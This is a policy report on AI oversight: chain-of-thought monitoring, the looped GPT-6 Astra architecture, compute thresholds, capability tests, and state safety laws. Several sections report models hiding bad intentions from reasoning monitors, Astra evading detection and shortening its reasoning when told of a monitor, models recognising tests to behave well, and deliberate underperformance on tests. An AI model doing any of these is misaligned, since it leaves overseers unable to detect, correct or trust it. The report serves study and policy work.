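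A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action or ask a person to review it. Monitors work partly because models that cheat on a task often write that they are going to. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

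The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed how useful a model's written reasoning can be. The agents' reasoning was one of the few sources investigators could use to work out what had happened, as the policy analyst Peter Wildeford pointed out in Kahn's (2026) *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. OpenAI later said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents, but the system had not been running at the time.

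The rule against training on this text rests largely on a March 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They warned that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide a bad intention without giving up the behaviour. The monitor's warnings stop whether the model has become better behaved or more secretive, so the developer cannot use them to tell which has happened.

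In July 2025, Korbak and 40 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, turned this concern into advice for the industry. They called monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) a "fragile" opportunity. They asked developers to measure it, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

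The advice had exceptions. A developer could accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a large improvement in alignment, or adopt an architecture without readable reasoning if it explained the decision in the system card. The authors signed as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

Some developers stated the rule themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

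### How developers can lose readable reasoning

A developer can damage the reasoning directly by rewarding a model for making it shorter, tidier or less offensive. Korbak and colleagues feared that showing the text to customers would encourage this, because a company would want it to look respectable. No leading US developer is known to have deliberately punished a released model for admitting to bad intentions. The nearest case is Claude Opus 4. The systems that judged its work during training could see its reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, attributes this to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid it in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

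Training can put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning even if graders, the AI models that score its work, see only the final answer. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write inoffensive answers may also make its reasoning more guarded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that researchers have observed this spillover and suggests that it could matter more than accidental grading of the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that spillover is a large part of why Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. No developer has publicly traced a released model's lower monitorability to spillover.

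A model's written reasoning can also become less readable without any pressure to look good. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers, which does little to keep the reasoning in ordinary English. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI reported on a recent case of misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside their reasoning.

Accidents are the best-documented way of breaking the norm. In each of these cases, graders could see reasoning that the developer had meant to keep from them:

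| Developer | Models | Share of training attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

Anthropic made two separate errors, and the larger one went unnoticed while it trained several models. Redwood Research argued that checking 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have exposed it. With 8% of samples affected, the chance of finding at least one in 100 is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, so a company also needs automatic tests.

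Redwood had praised OpenAI in the same article for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors, scanned its past training and found that it had made them too. Both companies disclosed their mistakes voluntarily, which suggests that their staff took the rule seriously. Even so, a company can break such a rule for months if nobody is responsible for checking that its training complies.

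OpenAI concluded that its error had probably done little harm. Monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and repeating the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, made no visible difference. Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

His remaining concern was about rare admissions. If a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and graders marked it down only then, they would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in every million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) These penalties would be too rare to show up in an average score, but in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the subject. The reviewer put the chance that training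 had suppressed admissions of this kind at roughly 3%.

A new architecture could end the norm of keeping reasoning readable even if no one breaks it, because a model that reasons without words produces no written reasoning. Davies and Bearman write that no frontier model is confirmed to reason this way. GPT-6 Astra is the closest known case.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped transformer. Such a model runs its calculations through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example looped through all its layers four times, it could do 400 steps without writing anything. It would no longer need to write out any working for a 350-step problem.

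Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, overstated how firm the norm was when he said that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Korbak and colleagues had asked developers only to think carefully about such designs and document their decisions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of that paper, replied to Adler that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

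Astra's reasoning did prove harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, in one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

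OpenAI also reported that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That comparison is hard to interpret if the monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 for the old model but only 40 for the new one. The flags would fall by half even though behaviour had not improved. Astra did better on other alignment tests too, so some of the improvement is probably real. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

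The architecture may not be the main cause of the decline. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architectural changes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that looping does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. A looped model may need to write less, but so may a larger ordinary model. OpenAI says Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning.

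If Raschka and Pachocki are right, this is a case of drift. Even a developer that fully follows the rule against training on the reasoning would get less protection from it with each more capable model, because fewer tasks would require the model to write out its steps.

Other developers have seen signs of the same trend. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at controlling its reasoning. Before Astra, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

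OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring, and it now runs a monitor whenever customers use Astra with tools. This takes significant computing power. It can make up for some of the lost information, but a monitor cannot flag a plan that the model never writes down.

### What a developer gives up by refusing an unreadable design

According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that refused the design would then need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. If a looped model cost $100 million a year to run, an equally good ordinary one would cost $200 million to $1 billion.

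A developer would probably give up less than that, because results from research models may not hold at the size of a frontier model, and because it could use a few loops, as OpenAI says it did, and keep some of the savings. But even a twofold saving would be hard to refuse, since a rival that took it could serve twice as many customers with the same number of chips, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models.

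Unreadable reasoning also protects trade secrets, because competitors cannot copy steps that a model never writes down. They can train their own models on a leading model's written reasoning, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing so.

But readable reasoning helps a developer find out what its agents are doing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks. Suppose a readable design costs an extra $500 million a year, and a similar incident would cost the company $2 billion in delays and lost sales. The design would pay for itself if it prevented one such incident every four years. Counting harm to the public, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts, would strengthen the case.

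Most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but Davies and Bearman see a collective-action problem in making the sacrifices it requires. Architectures are trade secrets, so a company could adopt one with unreadable reasoning long before its rivals noticed.

### Whether the norm can influence the next paradigm

One view is that the norm will end along with the kind of model it was made for. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer work for the purpose developers now use it for. OpenAI's conduct gives this view some support. It reported the decline, faced public criticism, including from a US senator, and released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

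Developers who value readable reasoning may instead choose architectures that preserve it. OpenAI says it limited the looping in Astra for this reason. In November, alongside Anthropic's training delay, Amodei said the company was assessing the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, Mathur reports.

An assessment is useful only if it can lead a company to reject a design, and Anthropic has not announced rejecting a more efficient one on these grounds. OpenAI's limit is better evidence that the norm can affect how a company builds a model, although the company is outsiders' only source for it. The norm seems to have influenced how much looping OpenAI used, but not whether it used any. Competition could lead OpenAI to raise that limit with each new model.

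A common standard would make the limit harder to move. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on a standard with precise technical specifications. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a possible measure. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of calculations that a model can do without putting anything into words. In the simplified example, it is 100 for the ordinary model and 400 for the looped one. A cap of 200 would rule out both the looped model and an ordinary model with 250 layers, which would address Raschka's point that larger models can hide reasoning too.

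Someone outside the company would have to check the architecture. Developers have already given METR access to the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms, which sets some precedent. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share with outside evaluators any architectural details highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks. Comparing results across developers is also difficult. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators of monitorability. Between them, leading developers have reported all five, but no single developer reports every one. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data in April, which gives other companies a possible common starting point.

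An unconditional commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could also be a mistake. Korbak and colleagues warned that it might prevent developers from using training methods that improve alignment more. OpenAI now wants to develop ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning. If those methods became reliable, developers could adopt a more efficient design without losing oversight. They are not yet reliable, so a company that switches early would give up a working safeguard before it has a replacement.

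## Compute thresholds and fixed capability tests

Governments and AI companies use fixed measures to decide which models need extra safeguards. Laws mostly rely on training compute, while companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Both measures tend to become outdated, because developers can change how they build models while the threshold or test stays the same.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

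Regulators want to know about a dangerous model before its release, and ideally before training ends. Nobody can fully test a model that doesn't exist yet, but its developer can estimate the training compute in advance. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include a formula that works for many language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would take about 2.4 × 10^25 calculations.

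*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several other reasons for using compute. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. At the chip speed Heim and Koessler quote, one Nvidia A100 would need about 1,000 years to do 10^25 calculations.

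| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Developer reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Model presumed to pose "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Model counts as a "frontier model" | Signed in September 2025 |

### How the link weakened

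OpenAI used to train each new GPT model with more compute than the last. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 calculations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

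Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. New methods for training reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning after pre-training, then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

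Competition influenced this choice. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a larger model. Market pressure thus helped weaken the link between compute and ability, even if OpenAI was not trying to evade a law. Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

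Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much. That advice soon became outdated. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

The EU and California avoided this problem by also counting training done after pre-training. But they count every calculation equally, and a calculation used for reinforcement learning may now improve a model far more than one used for pre-training.

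Neither law counts the compute a model uses to reason when it answers a customer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found the same gap in the US order. Developers can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate those answers if they are not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A developer that builds directly on another model's weights must count the compute used to train that model.

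Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations. Heim and Koessler expected this to weaken compute thresholds gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

### A more capable model below the line

Suppose model A is the 200-billion-parameter model described above. Its training takes 2.4 × 10^25 calculations, which puts it over the EU threshold. Model B has 50 billion parameters and is trained on the same amount of text, so its training takes 6 × 10^24 calculations and it stays under the threshold.

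Model B can catch up by reasoning for longer. Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is that using ten times as much compute to answer a question improves a model about as much as using five times as much to pre-train it.

- With ten times the usual compute per answer, B performs like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, which is better than A.
- With 100 times, it performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which would be over California's threshold as well.

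If B also learned from a trillion tokens written by A, its developer would have to add the roughly 4 × 10^23 calculations used to generate that text. B's total would still be well below 10^25.

Ord's rule is only approximate. Extra reasoning helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. But real models show a similar pattern. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, according to an estimate by Austria's regulator reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is much better at mathematics, although its pre-training took only about 3 × 10^24 calculations.

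### Attempts to correct the thresholds

The EU threshold has also come to cover more models than lawmakers intended, because cheaper chips let companies well behind the frontier afford 10^25 calculations. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. A higher threshold would miss even more models like B.

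The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technology. It made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives 10^25.

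The same kind of drift distorted Japan's electoral map. The AI Act does contain two ways to correct individual cases. A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model under the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

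California has a weaker procedure. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which companies the bill covered, according to a description quoted in a California Legislature analysis. The final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Legislators would have to change the law to adopt them.

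The department must also consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell in advance if it applies to them. Compute does well on all three, while a capability test is harder to apply before training. The department may therefore recommend a new compute threshold instead of a better measure.

Ord considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover model B, but regulators would have to decide which training qualifies. Counting the compute that customers use would be harder still, because the same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not another.

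Ansari instead rates 20 ways to monitor or control models while people use them. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already run, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state that operated the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring a training run does.

### The defence that a threshold is only a filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, then using tests of each model to determine the safeguards. They never claimed that compute measures danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly defends compute as an easy but imperfect way to find models that may be dangerous.

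This deals well with the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model has to do some extra testing, but the results can show that stronger safeguards are unnecessary. It does little about any dangerous models that thresholds miss, since those may never be tested. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if it learns about them some other way.

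### Tests that most models pass

The filter defence also depends on the tests being informative. Many tests for dangerous abilities cover only some of the skills that an attack would need. Failing such a test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous, because it could still lack the other skills.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a harmless one 5% of the time. The result then changes the estimate a great deal:

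- If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%.
- If it passes, the chance rises to about 69%.

Now suppose models improve until harmless ones pass 95% of the time. The test is then saturated, because a pass raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.4% and the developer learns almost nothing. Anthropic faced this problem when its models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge.

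METR has a similar problem with its tests of how well models work independently. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If a model completed four of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and measure how long people take to finish them. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take 16 hours and had three people try each one, the attempts alone would take 2,400 hours of skilled work. A developer in a close race has little reason to wait for the results.

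### Models that recognise a test

A test can also become less informative if models can tell that it is a test. They may recognize it from artificial details, such as an invented company or a temptation that appears too conveniently. Some models have written in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, testers will see it misbehave only 2% of the time. Running more of the same tests would make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10%. A model could also fail a test on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. If it could do that, the developer could no longer treat a failure as reassuring.

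More capable models are likely to be better at noticing details that show they are being tested, so an unchanged test may become less reliable with each generation. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but that becomes harder if the model writes down less of its reasoning. They can also make tests more realistic by copying the tasks, tools and records that the model would encounter in ordinary use.

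### Anthropic's new threshold for AI research

In March 2025, Anthropic split its capability threshold for AI research in two rather than let it become outdated. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite replaced both thresholds with a single one. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had already used this as its working definition of the higher threshold, so in effect it dropped only the lower one.

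There is a good case that this change was a correction. A model might do everything a junior researcher does without speeding up research much, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power, so the pace of progress is closer to what people fear. Anthropic also argued that its old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep, and think safety frameworks have to change as models improve.

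But the new threshold gives a later warning. It is also hard to measure, because hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up research too, and Anthropic has to judge how much of the speedup is due to AI. The threshold does contain a number, whereas Google DeepMind removed a similar figure from its own framework.

Anthropic also weakened what the threshold requires. Under the old policy, if a model reached the lower threshold, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" of this kind, but does not promise to make one itself. Its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

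The new definition can be defended as a correction, but dropping the affirmative case was a retreat. Anthropic could have changed the definition and kept requiring the affirmative case, because a company that decides its old threshold was poorly defined still needs to explain why its model is safe.

### Numbers, tests and the habit of measuring

The compute thresholds are still in law, but the protection they provide has weakened. California adopted the 10^26 figure from the US order, so it outlasted the order itself, and the EU's 10^25 threshold is still in force. Individual capability tests have lasted less well, because developers learn little from a test that nearly every model passes.

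The habit of measuring models before release has lasted better than any of these particular measures. Ord, Ansari, and Heim and Koessler all accept that compute is an imperfect guide, but they look for ways to supplement it rather than suggesting that regulators stop measuring. Anthropic also kept a threshold for AI research when it abandoned the old ones.

Compute thresholds and fixed capability tests protect people only if someone keeps replacing the ones that no longer work. Governments have been slow to do this. Companies can do it quickly, but they also decide whether the replacements are stricter, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to choose a threshold that its next model will not reach.

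## Published safety frameworks and the laws that adopted them

Companies now write most of their capability thresholds into safety frameworks. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but between September 2025 and July 2026 three American states passed laws that make them compulsory for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act introduced similar duties. The laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they let the company decide most of what goes into it.

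### From the White House to Seoul

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues measured how well the companies kept the commitments without such regulations and found an average score of 53%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with scores of at least 60%. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed early also tended to do better. The companies that scored lower were not necessarily less sincere. Apple, which came last, had signed only five months before the study's cutoff, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

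At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments, so most of what the White House asked for was achievable. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where only five scored any points.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This promise was easier for outsiders to check, but publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will follow it. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Elon Musk's xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025, and a fuller version six months after its own deadline. The fuller version barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

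Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such cases, so hers is a critic's account.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 turned the Seoul promise into a legal duty. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are over the law's compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page explains. The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*:

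1. The company publishes a framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also comply with the framework.
2. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.
3. With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report, so California has put that norm into law too.
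4. It regularly sends the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

New York's legislature passed a harsher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The law also gives the state's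 financial regulator broad power to write further rules.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must still show that it complies with the Act. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

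| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Publication | Framework; report with each model | Similar to California | Framework; report with each model | Summaries where necessary |
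| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | Yes |
| Changes to the framework | Justification within 30 days | Similar to California | At least one update a year | Explanation to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

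The penalties differ greatly in size. Early in 2026, Anthropic was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million penalty would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be about $600 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. A company would gain little by writing a separate framework for each state.

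### Who decides what a framework contains

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten topics. The developer must define thresholds but can choose how high to set them. Two companies could both comply even if one required protection against state-level hackers for a dangerous model and the other required only ordinary corporate security.

New York's law takes a similar approach. In findings published by the New York State Senate, legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Senator Andrew Gounardes has since introduced a bill, available on the Senate's site, that would make the regulator set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The existing law therefore probably doesn't contain such standards.

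A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks can also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one company promises to run ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises three and runs all three. Only the first company has broken the law, although it ran three times as many tests, so it has a reason to promise fewer next time.

Anthropic seems to have found a way around this problem. It had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply. Gallagher describes this framework as much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the document it had written for California.

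This is good evidence that the law leaves the content to the company, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith. If Anthropic had risked a fine whenever it missed a goal in its voluntary policy, it might have removed the more demanding goals. Keeping two documents let it continue to publish those goals. The public still loses something, because the state can enforce only the weaker document.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, considers the loose requirements a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good standards. The history of compute thresholds supports his view. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but doesn't think companies should write their own either. She points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees it, and companies cannot choose the rules that auditors apply to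 them.

Illinois's audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they won't strengthen a weak one. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was so easy to follow. The EU code goes further by naming risks that every signatory must assess, such as loss of control over a model, but signatories still set their own limits on how much risk is acceptable.

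Rost's test for accountability has three conditions: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. He rates the US regulator of medical devices as strong on all three, partly because it can take a product off the market. SB 53 mainly helps outsiders observe what companies do. A company that changes its framework must publish a justification, but no official has to accept it, and the penalty for a breach is a fine rather than an order to withdraw the model.

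### Enforcement so far

The first serious dispute under the new laws concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had not put adequate ones in place. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

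OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI's reading would make the safeguard weak, because a company that cannot measure an ability can always say it has not found that ability. An honest mistake may not be a full defence, because the California law excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith but has no similar excuse for breaking a framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue, and he is not known to have brought a case over the release.

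The Midas Project also questioned Google's conduct that month. After Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, it scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then that Google had done more. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

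SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" model. But the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are large enough to count. The developer therefore helps define when the duty applies, which would make a case like Google's hard to prosecute.

Even a successful case might not deter a company. Suppose a week of extra testing would cost it $20 million in lost sales, and it sees a one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine for skipping the tests. Skipping them would save 80 times the expected fine of $250,000. The state could ask for more if it counted several violations, but the penalty section does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts once or every day. A company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

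The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may have more power over the companies. In autumn 2026 it was investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agency is likely to demand documents and testimony from executives. Consumer protection law could also apply to voluntary promises, because a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may be deceiving its customers.

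### Repeal and delay

Writing a norm into law does not always make it last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made some reporting compulsory, but President Trump revoked it 15 months later without needing a vote in Congress. The voluntary commitments from the same period remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note. Ending those would have required each company to withdraw its own.

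Legislators can also delay a law before it takes full effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU in July 2026 postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay did not apply to the duties that the code of practice covers. That may be because leading developers had already written safety frameworks, whereas thousands of ordinary businesses would have had to prepare for the high-risk rules.

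Colorado went further, replacing its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026 with one that mainly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. xAI and the US Justice Department had sued to stop the 2024 law, but no court had ruled when the state replaced it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits contributed to this displacement.

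### Attempts at federal preemption

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025, some legislators tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

The Trump administration then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and cut off some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to cancel a state law.

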